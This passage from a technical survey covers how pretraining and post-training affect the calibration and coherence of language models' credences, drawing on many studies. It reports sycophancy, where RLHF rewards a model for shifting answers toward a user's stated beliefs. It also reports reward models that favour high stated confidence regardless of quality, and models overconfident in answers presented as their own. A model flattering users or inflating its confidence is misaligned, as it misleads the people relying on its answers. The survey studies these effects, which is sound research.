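To see why the two quantities match, suppose the bettor's opponent first picks a probability distribution over worlds, which gives the claims probabilities q. The bettor then does best by staking everything on the claim whose price is furthest from q, so the opponent does best by picking the distribution that makes this gap smallest. By the minimax theorem, which Andrews and Sarkar use in their proof, the result is the same if the bettor moves first.

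### A proper score on related questions favors coherence

Moving these prices to 0.65 and 0.35 also lowers the Brier score, as in the earlier example. The table gives the summed squared errors for each outcome.

| Credences in claim and negation | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The coherent pair's penalty is 0.045 lower in both cases. On a graph with one axis per credence, the coherent pairs form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose endpoints are the two possible worlds. The closest point on that segment to (0.8, 0.5) is (0.65, 0.35). By the Pythagorean theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to both endpoints by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045.

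Joyce's result is that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove this for any continuous proper score and any finite set of claims. They also prove that no other set does at least as well as a coherent one in every possible world. The best replacement for an incoherent set depends on the score. Under log loss, for example, replacing credences of 0.8 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation with 2/3 and 1/3 lowers the total penalty by about 0.105 whether the claim is true or false.

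A developer who applied a proper score to both a claim and its negation, using the true answers, would therefore give the model an incentive to be coherent. The incentive is weak for small errors, because correcting an error reduces squared error by the square of its size. If the credences were each off by 0.015 instead of 0.15, correcting them would reduce squared error by only 0.00045.

### The next-token loss scores text, one context at a time

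Pretraining uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, to score a model's predictions of the text that comes next. That text includes an enormous number of questions and answers, but the loss doesn't measure whether the claims in them are true.

The dominance argument therefore fails. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, but the answer to "Is it the case that A?" can be "yes" in one document while the answer to "Is it the case that not A?" is "yes" in another. All four combinations of answers are possible, and no pair of probabilities has a higher loss than another in all four. No term in the loss compares the two questions, so if the answer is "yes" in 80% of documents for the first question and 50% for the second, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 minimize the loss.

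The loss is still compatible with coherence, since its minimum would be coherent if documents always answered both questions truthfully. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models directly on consistency, but they accept that it may also emerge from losses that score each input separately. This would require regular data, a sufficiently flexible model and broad enough coverage of related questions. Training would also have to find the correction, which would require a model asked about A to take account of what it would say about not A.

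### Two authors with different styles

Even perfect training can produce incoherence if the answers in the data depend on how people write. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves this in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* with a corpus by two self-consistent authors. The first always asserts a claim and the second always denies it. They contribute equal amounts of text, but the first tends to write in style 1 and the second in style 2. If the correlation between author and style is ρ, each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2.

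Suppose ρ is 0.4, so the first author wrote 70% of the text in style 1 and 30% of the text in style 2. A perfect next-token predictor then assigns the claim a probability of 0.7 in style 1 and 0.3 in style 2. A bettor can sell a share in the claim at 0.7 in style 1 and buy one at 0.3 in style 2. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, so the bettor makes a profit of 0.4 for one share on each side, or 0.2 per unit staked.

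Next-token training favors this gap, because assigning a probability of 0.5 in both styles would raise the log loss. More data or a larger model would only bring the probabilities closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

The predictor is coherent within each style, because a weighted average of two coherent authors' credences is also coherent. In style 1, for example, it gives the claim 0.7 and the negation 0.3. The theorem therefore explains why a model's credence might change when the style of the question changes, but not why its credences in a claim and its negation might fail to sum to 1 within a single style.

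Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has done nothing irrational, since style is real evidence about who is writing and a good predictor should use it. But Dragonevskiy argues that the situation changes once people use the model to answer questions, because the user chooses the style of the question, and that choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. A developer who regards two wordings as equivalent wants the same credence for both, but the training loss contains no information about which wordings those are.

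The reply holds for a model that people use as a source of answers. The original predictor can still be right about text, though, because "an author writing in style 1 will assert this" and "an author writing in style 2 will assert this" are different events with different probabilities.

Dragonevskiy also concludes that only a loss term linking different contexts can close the gap. That is true if the corpus stays fixed, but a developer can also change it. If SFT examples gave the same answer in both styles, ordinary log loss would favor equal credences, at least for questions like those in the examples. Dragonevskiy found gaps between question formats in small instruction-tuned models, though these could have causes other than the one in the theorem.

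### Contradictory training data

Hofweber and colleagues give a more general reason not to expect coherence from a base model. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so even their conflicting evidence is about something coherent. A language model learns from text, which does contain contradictions, and a model that captures it faithfully should reproduce them.

The argument is persuasive for yes-or-no beliefs, but it needs a further step for credences, because disagreement between authors does not by itself make an average incoherent. If half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, a predictor that gives 0.5 to the claim and 0.5 to its negation satisfies the complement rule. The average becomes incoherent when the mix of authors varies with the wording, as in Dragonevskiy's example, or when individual authors are themselves incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar note that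 researchers have extensively documented incoherent probability judgments in people.

Training might still filter out false answers and leave a consistent picture of the world. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a version of this idea by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability the models gave the correct solution with the total they gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50% of this combined probability.

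When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was 49%, and comparing only solutions of equal length did not raise it above 50%. Another false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, left the correct solution a small advantage, at 56%. Training therefore slightly weakened random errors but usually left a consistent false system intact. Krestnikov did not test any rule of probability, and these models are small, but the result fits Dragonevskiy's assumption that a model learns to imitate both authors and does not choose between them.

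### Whether negation itself causes failure

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, claim that language models must make errors with negation, whatever their training data. They argue that a model's probabilities of writing a sentence and of writing its negation sum to less than 1, because the model also gives some probability to other sentences. The probabilities that a claim and its negation are true must sum to exactly 1. They also argue that every logical truth should have probability 1, but there are infinitely many of them, and a model cannot be certain to write every one.

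The proof is correct about the probabilities of sentences, but these are not credences. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out that next-token probabilities are hard to interpret as probabilities of truth because they show how a model divides its probability among competing continuations. For example, a model might write "Paris is in France" with probability 0.002 and "Paris is not in France" with probability 0.00001. The proof still allows it to give "yes" a share of 0.99 when asked whether the first sentence is true and 0.01 when asked about the second.

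Asher and Bhar extend the argument to chains of reasoning. If each step has a probability of 0.99, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of only 0.37. They conclude that errors become inevitable as chains grow. But the remaining probability might go to other valid steps or other wordings of the same step, so a low probability for one chain does not show that the model is likely to make a mistake.

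Asher and Bhar's account of the mechanism is more useful than the impossibility claim. A transformer processes "not" like any other token, by mixing its representation with those of the surrounding words. No built-in operation turns the probability of A into one minus that probability, so the model must learn the complement rule from examples, and negated sentences are relatively rare. Asher and Bhar added external rules that calculate the probability of a negated sentence from that of the positive one. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose by 13% on one dataset with negation and 91% on another. This suggests that the models they tested handled negation poorly, though not that every language model must.

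### Why nobody can check full coherence at scale

A loss that enforced every rule across every claim would also require too much computation to be practical. The linear program that computes arbitrage profit has to account for every possible world, and n logically unrelated claims allow 2ⁿ of them, which is more than a billion for thirty claims.

Cleverer algorithms can often avoid listing every world, but probably not always. Deciding whether some probability distribution fits a given set of credences is called probabilistic satisfiability, a problem that goes back to George Boole in the nineteenth century. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) reports that the problem is NP-complete, even for some kinds of claims whose ordinary logical consistency is easy to check. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's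 size.

Developers can check small groups of claims instead. Dragonevskiy shows that if a bettor may use at most a fixed number of claims, the time to search for Dutch books grows only polynomially with the total number of claims. Such checks can miss Dutch books that require more claims. Suppose at most one of three candidates can win an election, and a model gives each a credence of 0.4. Any two of these credences are coherent because they sum to 0.8, but all three together are incoherent because their sum, 1.2, exceeds 1. Selling one share in each candidate guarantees a profit of at least 0.2, or about 0.067 per unit staked.

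Dragonevskiy goes too far in inferring that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only to a degree, because producing a coherent set of credences can be easier than verifying an arbitrary one. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's credences are coherent and easy to calculate. Coherence is difficult when the forecaster must also give sensible credences to uncertain claims. Intractability also doesn't explain why a model would give incoherent credences to a single claim and its negation, since checking them only requires adding two numbers.

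### What RLHF and RLVR leave unscored

Post-training changes what developers score but usually keeps the practice of scoring one response at a time. Pres and colleagues contrast the rewards in RLHF and RLVR with an objective that depends on the responses to two related prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1),\; y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_2)}\bigl[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\bigr]$$

Here φ is high if responses y₁ and y₂ are consistent with each other as answers to prompts x₁ and x₂. Standard RLHF and RLVR have no such term.

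RLHF can even reward inconsistency. Pres and colleagues discuss sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift their answers toward the beliefs a user expresses. A rater who sees only one conversation may find each answer reasonable. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.5 before RLHF, agreeing with the user earns an extra reward of 0.1, and the drift penalty has strength β = 0.1. The best policy then assigns the claim 0.73 when the user believes it and 0.27 when the user doubts it. A bettor could earn 0.23 per unit staked from the difference.

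RLVR does not favor agreement in this way, and a model that answered every question correctly would never contradict itself. But on questions the model cannot settle, the reward separately pushes each answer probability toward 0 or 1. The table uses the earlier formula for reward training with β = 0.1 and assumes the starting credences are calibrated within each group of questions the model cannot tell apart.

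| Claim and negation before | Claim and negation after | Arbitrage profit before | Arbitrage profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.992 and 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.999 and 0.083 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.917 and 0.769 | 0.075 | 0.34 |

Pushing credences toward 0 and 1 leaves a coherent pair coherent, even though its calibration gets much worse. If the pair is incoherent but both credences agree on whether the claim or its negation is more likely, the push can hide most of the incoherence. If the model favors both the claim and its negation, the incoherence grows. Theory therefore does not predict whether RLVR will raise or lower the arbitrage profit of answer probabilities, and a fall in that profit may reflect saturation alone.

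Adding a confidence score to the reward helps only indirectly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with each answer and use the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary RLVR pays the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Here the second term is a Brier score, so coherent confidences would earn more in total if training included enough related questions with known answers. But the reward still contains no comparison between one answer and another, and it cannot be calculated at all for questions whose answers nobody knows.

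Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty. The penalty would score related credences together without needing the correct answers. But it would be zero even for a model that treated an arbitrary possible world as certain, so a developer would have to combine it with a score that depends on the truth.

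## Calibration of released base models and their post-trained versions

Some developers release both a base model and its post-trained version, so researchers can compare their calibration on the same questions. The results mostly agree with the theory. Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly, and post-training usually makes them overconfident. The size of the change depends heavily on the question format and on how researchers calculate the error.

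### Base models on multiple-choice questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), an influential early study from Anthropic, tested four base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The researchers labeled the possible answers to each question with letters and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The questions came from several benchmarks, including BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

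The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples. Accuracy and calibration were not clearly related across the BIG-Bench tasks, so a model could do poorly on a task and still give suitably low probabilities to its answers.

The large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions on which Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail. The multiple-choice format may explain this, because picking the true answer from a list that also includes the misconception is a different task from producing an answer unaided.

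This result depends on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help. Kadavath and colleagues also showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated in this format too, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1. But when it judged an answer it had generated, with no solved examples in the prompt, its probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

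### Before and after post-training

The GPT-4 plot that Laird and Christiano discussed comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, the base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074.

An error of 0.074 sounds modest, but the plot pools the probabilities of all four options, which limits how large the error can get. Take a model that is right 85% of the time and always puts all its probability on one option. Its chosen options have a gap of 0.15. Each of the other three is correct 5% of the time but has a probability of 0, a gap of 0.05. The pooled error is

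$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.15 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.05 = 0.075$$

GPT-4 answered 85.5% of English MMLU questions correctly. If its accuracy on OpenAI's subset was similar, and OpenAI weighted the bins by size, as is usual, an ECE of 0.074 is close to the worst possible. An ECE based only on each question's top answer could have been about twice as large, so the GPT-4 figures are not directly comparable with those from most other studies.

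Open models made it possible to look more closely. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compared Meta's Llama models with post-trained versions on seven tasks. One comparison, on MMLU, paired the 33-billion-parameter Llama-1 with Vicuna, a chat model made from it:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference |
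|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 33B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 0.3 points |
| Vicuna 33B | 58.6% | 76.3% | 17.7 points |

Vicuna was barely more accurate than Llama-1, but its mean confidence was 18 points higher. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so Vicuna's was at least 17.7 points. Llama-1's small difference is weaker evidence about its calibration, because overconfidence on some questions could cancel underconfidence on others.

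Vicuna's developers trained it only with SFT, on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so its overconfidence can't come from reward training. Vicuna is therefore a counterexample to the rule that SFT preserves calibration and only reward training harms it. This is consistent with the log-loss argument, because that argument covers only questions like those in the training data, and exam questions are unlike most chat conversations.

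Averaged over all seven tasks, every post-trained model that He and colleagues tested had a higher ECE than its base model. But the base models needed solved examples to do well. Without them, a base model often gave little probability to any of the letters A to D, because a document could continue in many other ways, so it looked underconfident. Five examples showed it the expected format and greatly improved its calibration.

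The same problem was smaller when the prompt already included the opening bracket of an answer such as "(B)". Post-trained models readily answered with a letter, and solved examples barely changed their calibration. A comparison without examples can therefore make post-training look better than it is, because part of the base model's error comes from uncertainty about the format rather than the answer.

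### Answers in the model's own words

In the broadest comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues used open-ended questions rather than lettered options. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets, the school-level GSM8K and the mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer with a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought, and included five solved examples in the required style in every prompt.

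The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and used simple text processing or another language model to group those that gave the same answer. They measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer, whereas the multiple-choice studies used the probability the model assigned to an answer.

They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, which weights nearby confidences smoothly instead of grouping them into bins. They set the smoothing width to 0.05, so the results should resemble an ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

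| | Word or sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained models | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts. Size also made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they used questions with lettered answer options. Small models may have more trouble with that format than with judging their own uncertainty.

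The base models were underconfident on GSM8K with chain of thought because their most common answer was almost always correct, even though often only a weak plurality of chains reached it. For example, if 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 make a variety of mistakes, the model's confidence is 0.6 but its most common answer is right. If this happens on every question, accuracy is 100% and the calibration error is 0.4. The miscalibration came from the reasoning rather than the subject, because the same base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately.

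Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their proposed mechanism by training extra weights to predict how five Qwen2.5 base models would answer GSM8K questions. The models whose answers were easy to predict were better calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor when the models used chain of thought, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. These results support the mechanism, but they come from only one model family and one dataset, so they don't establish that it holds generally.

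Zephyr's released checkpoints make it possible to separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Zephyr is a chat model built on the base model Mistral-7B, and its developers released one version after SFT and another after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. Zephyr therefore fits the theory better than Vicuna does. The Zephyr and Vicuna evaluations used different base models, SFT data, questions and readouts, and any of these differences could explain why SFT harmed calibration more in Vicuna than in Zephyr.

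A newer model's lower calibration error may reflect only its higher accuracy, because accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so a model that is right 95% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 5 percentage points on average. Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration beyond this limit.

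### Newer models and exceptions

Most newer pairs show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests six pairs on MMLU. It tests each post-trained model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once in its usual chat format, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's, to see whether the overconfidence comes from post-training itself or from the format.

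| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained (plain) | ECE, post-trained (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
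| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7, so the format explains only a small part of the change. The increase ranged from about 5 points for the larger Llama model to 36 for the smaller Gemma model, whose final ECE is about as high as if the model were certain of every answer.

These pairs cannot show which stage of post-training caused the change, because developers rarely release a checkpoint after each stage. The difference between Llama and Gemma could come from SFT data, preference tuning, reinforcement learning or a combination.

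Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize the literature as showing that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration. That is a fair summary of the average result, but some studies have found exceptions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and post-trained models on sorting requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. The post-trained model was worse calibrated in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. The test based confidence on the probability of the text each model generated. A base model might therefore receive a low confidence score because its probability is spread over several wordings of the same answer, and post-training could improve the ECE by making the output more uniform.

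*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) shows that calibration results depend on the scoring method. It compared methods that score the text of each possible answer with one that lists the answers and scores their letters. ECE fell after post-training for some models on some tasks, such as OLMo-7B and Qwen-72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. But with lettered answers and an error measure that counted every option, calibration got worse for every model on every task.

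Some exceptions seem to depend on the developer. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated the GPT-4 comparison on four multiple-choice benchmarks with open models from five providers. Many post-trained models put almost all their probability on one letter whatever the question, but Mistral's models were an exception.

Models trained to reason at length before answering varied in calibration. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral gave extreme probabilities, like most other post-trained models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. The reasoning of these two models tended to cover several options, while that of gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. Müller and colleagues hypothesize that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the training details.

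The Qwen3 result appears to conflict with the table above, where post-training made Qwen3 much worse calibrated. But Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured the probabilities before the model had reasoned, and Müller and colleagues measured them afterwards. Once a model has written that B is correct, it will give "B" a probability near 1. A credence measured after reasoning therefore depends on the content of the reasoning, and a comparison with a base model's immediate answer involves a difference in task as well as in training.

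Müller and colleagues also plot the whole distribution of confidences, because a low ECE can hide a loss of discrimination.

In another part of their study, post-trained models wrote long answers to science and mathematics questions. Of the four confidence readouts tested, only sampled confidence, measured by agreement between repeated answers, was well calibrated. This seems to contradict the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that sampled confidence is often miscalibrated after post-training. Part of the disagreement may arise because one of the newer study's main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even if every credence is 20 points too high. Models in the newer study also judged each multiple-choice option separately, and this part of the study didn't include base models. The results support sampled confidence as the best of the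 four readouts for post-trained models, but they don't show that post-training leaves its calibration unharmed.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format has a larger effect when a researcher asks a model to assess an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six post-trained models an MMLU question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They tested all four answer options for each question and measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "true", a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which they converted to numbers.

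| Readout | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Extra ECE | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 26.1 points | 22.2 points |

The first two columns of numbers are averages over the six open models. All six were more confident in answers presented as their own, by between 1.5 points (the larger Llama model, stated percentages) and 46 points (the larger Qwen model, verbal scale). GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers presented as its own.

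Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to give it. That would often be a sensible inference, because answers a model chooses itself are right much more often than randomly chosen options. In this experiment, however, the researchers supplied every answer and three-quarters of them were wrong, so any general increase in confidence was bound to raise the error. The percentage version of the question also changed the wording slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer".

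The effect also appeared on questions without lettered options. On GSM8K and on MMLU questions without listed answers, confidence increased by an average of 7.5 to 20 points, depending on the dataset and readout. Moving the answer to the user's message is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence without retraining.

The credences in the four options were also incoherent, summing to far more than 100%. The average sum was between about 135% and 243%, depending on the readout, when the answers came from the user, and between about 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's own. The questions and options were the same in both versions, so the difference was due to who appeared to have given the answer.

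### How much a temperature can repair

If post-training only makes a model's probabilities more extreme, raising the temperature should reverse the change. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in a brief experiment with a model Anthropic trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations.

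This suggests that RLHF had mostly rescaled the information in the probabilities rather than destroying it. The calibration curves also came close to the diagonal, which requires accuracy to rise with confidence. That is stronger evidence than a low ECE alone, which can also result from flattening uninformative probabilities until they match the model's average accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature adjustment can repair.

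He and colleagues applied the same temperature of 2.5 to Llama-2-Chat 70B and reported results for each of the 57 MMLU subjects. This temperature was too low for some subjects and too high for others. The average ECE across subjects fell from 17.4 to 11.2 points. Calibration improved in 42 subjects but got worse in 15, mostly ones where the error was already small. ECE fell from 31.3 to 7.7 points in professional law but rose from 6.5 to 17.8 in marketing.

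They did somewhat better by fitting a separate temperature for each subject, choosing the one that brought the chat model's probabilities on five example questions closest to the base model's in KL divergence. This lowered the average ECE to 9.6 points. The method doesn't use the correct answers to judge the chat model, which is useful because accuracy on five questions is a very unreliable guide to overall accuracy. But it requires access to a well-calibrated base model.

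These averages would probably not reach zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, which leaves so few in each bin that the model would show an error of several points on those subjects by chance. The remaining error is therefore an unreliable measure of how much information post-training destroyed.

Temperature scaling is less useful when a model's reported probabilities are already at 1.0. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini had a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Any correction that uses only this confidence must give all of a model's answers at 1.0 the same credence, even if some are much more likely to be right than others.

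Recalibration still brought the average ECE below 5% on most of the benchmarks in that study, and GPT-4o's never exceeded 4.8%. A model can therefore have a low error after recalibration even when detail is lost at the top of the scale. That detail may still exist in the network's raw scores and have been lost only through rounding. OpenAI has not released the base versions of these models, so outside researchers cannot check whether post-training caused so many values to cluster at 1.0.

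## Controlled training runs that isolate one stage's effect on calibration

Comparisons of released models rarely show which stage of training changed their calibration. Controlled experiments start from one model, apply one kind of training and measure calibration before and after. Their results conflict, mostly because they use different starting models, error measures and ways of reading out confidence.

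### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Zhu, Xu and colleagues tracked calibration through pretraining and post-training in an early study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023). For pretraining, they used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each.

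Zhu and colleagues gave the models three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its top choice and computed ECE with ten bins.

On ordinary text, every Pythia model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ECE fell very early in training and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. This fits the log-loss argument, in which a model has to correct its confidence but does not have to know much. Size and further training both improved calibration more on names than on ordinary text.

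The MMLU result is weaker evidence. ECE fell with model size, but accuracy stayed barely above chance at every size, and a model at chance accuracy can be calibrated just by spreading its probability evenly over the four options. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that larger models are more aware of what they can't do.

For instruction tuning, the researchers trained Meta's LLaMA-7B separately on two datasets, cut to the same size, and made three passes over each. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. Calibration generally got worse, and it worsened further with more passes. It worsened more with Alpaca, which the researchers attribute to that dataset's repetitive content, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

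Calibration worsened much less with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Further passes over the data often changed ECE by only about 0.001. Overfitting could explain this pattern. The theory predicts calibration only if training stops before the loss on new text starts to rise, and repeated passes over a small dataset can easily continue past that point.

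In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that SFT can greatly improve calibration. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all labels. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

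SFT lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

The training data probably explain most of the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of questions that they tested, including whether an answer was correct, so the log loss scored the same probabilities that they later measured. Zhu and colleagues tuned on general instructions and tested on other material, where the log-loss argument does not guarantee calibration.

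The starting models also differed. LLaMA-7B was a base model and had little miscalibration to remove, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already overconfident.

Xie and colleagues also had to protect the model's other abilities. Training it on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered its accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%.

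A model's probabilities can become more extreme without becoming less calibrated, as long as accuracy rises too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the released checkpoints of Zephyr and of Tülu 3, which went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, and reports that first-token probabilities became more concentrated at every stage. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that Zephyr's calibration suffered mainly at the DPO stage, so concentration alone does not identify which stage harmed calibration.

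### Reward models that favor stated confidence

Zhu and colleagues also trained their Alpaca-tuned model further with RLHF, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. GPT-4, rather than people, had ranked the responses used to train the reward model. ECE had not risen significantly after three passes.

This result is weak evidence about RLHF in general. The PPO run used LoRA, which had also limited the damage from instruction tuning. The model was already miscalibrated when PPO began, so the experiment did not test how PPO affects a well-calibrated model.

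Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, suspected that RLHF could inflate a model's stated confidence because reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality.

They tested this with RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is better than the other. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested a standard reward model and a DPO-trained model, whose probabilities also imply a reward.

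| Responses compared | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Better and worse, without confidence | Better response scores higher |
| Better response, with high and low confidence | High confidence scores higher |
| Worse response, with high and low confidence | High confidence scores higher |
| Better with low confidence, worse with high confidence | Worse response wins much more often than without confidence |

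The middle two rows are the clearest evidence because their responses differ only in the attached confidence score. A reward model that accounted for quality would penalize high confidence in a bad response.

This bias can directly train a model to state high confidence only if the model states confidence during training. Leng and colleagues ran PPO with the same reward model both when no prompts asked for confidence and when a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. The table averages their results for Llama-3-8B over six question sets that the model answered without reasoning. The last two rows show their proposed corrections.

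| Training | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only (starting model) | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| PPO, no requests for confidence | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO, with requests for confidence | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO, adjusted reward | 0.334 | 0.542 |

In this comparison, ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six question sets, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it harms calibration. When the prompts requested confidence, PPO raised ECE above the starting model's on five of the six sets and reduced AUROC almost to chance. This supports the proposed mechanism, though the effect was smaller and less consistent for Mistral-7B.

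Their first correction retrains the reward model so that high confidence raises the score of a good response and lowers the score of a bad one. Let R be the score, y₊ the better response, y₋ the worse one, and h and l high and low stated confidence. With σ as the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_+,h)-R(y_+,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_-,l)-R(y_-,h)\bigr)$$

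Their other correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before scoring the response, then compares the score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

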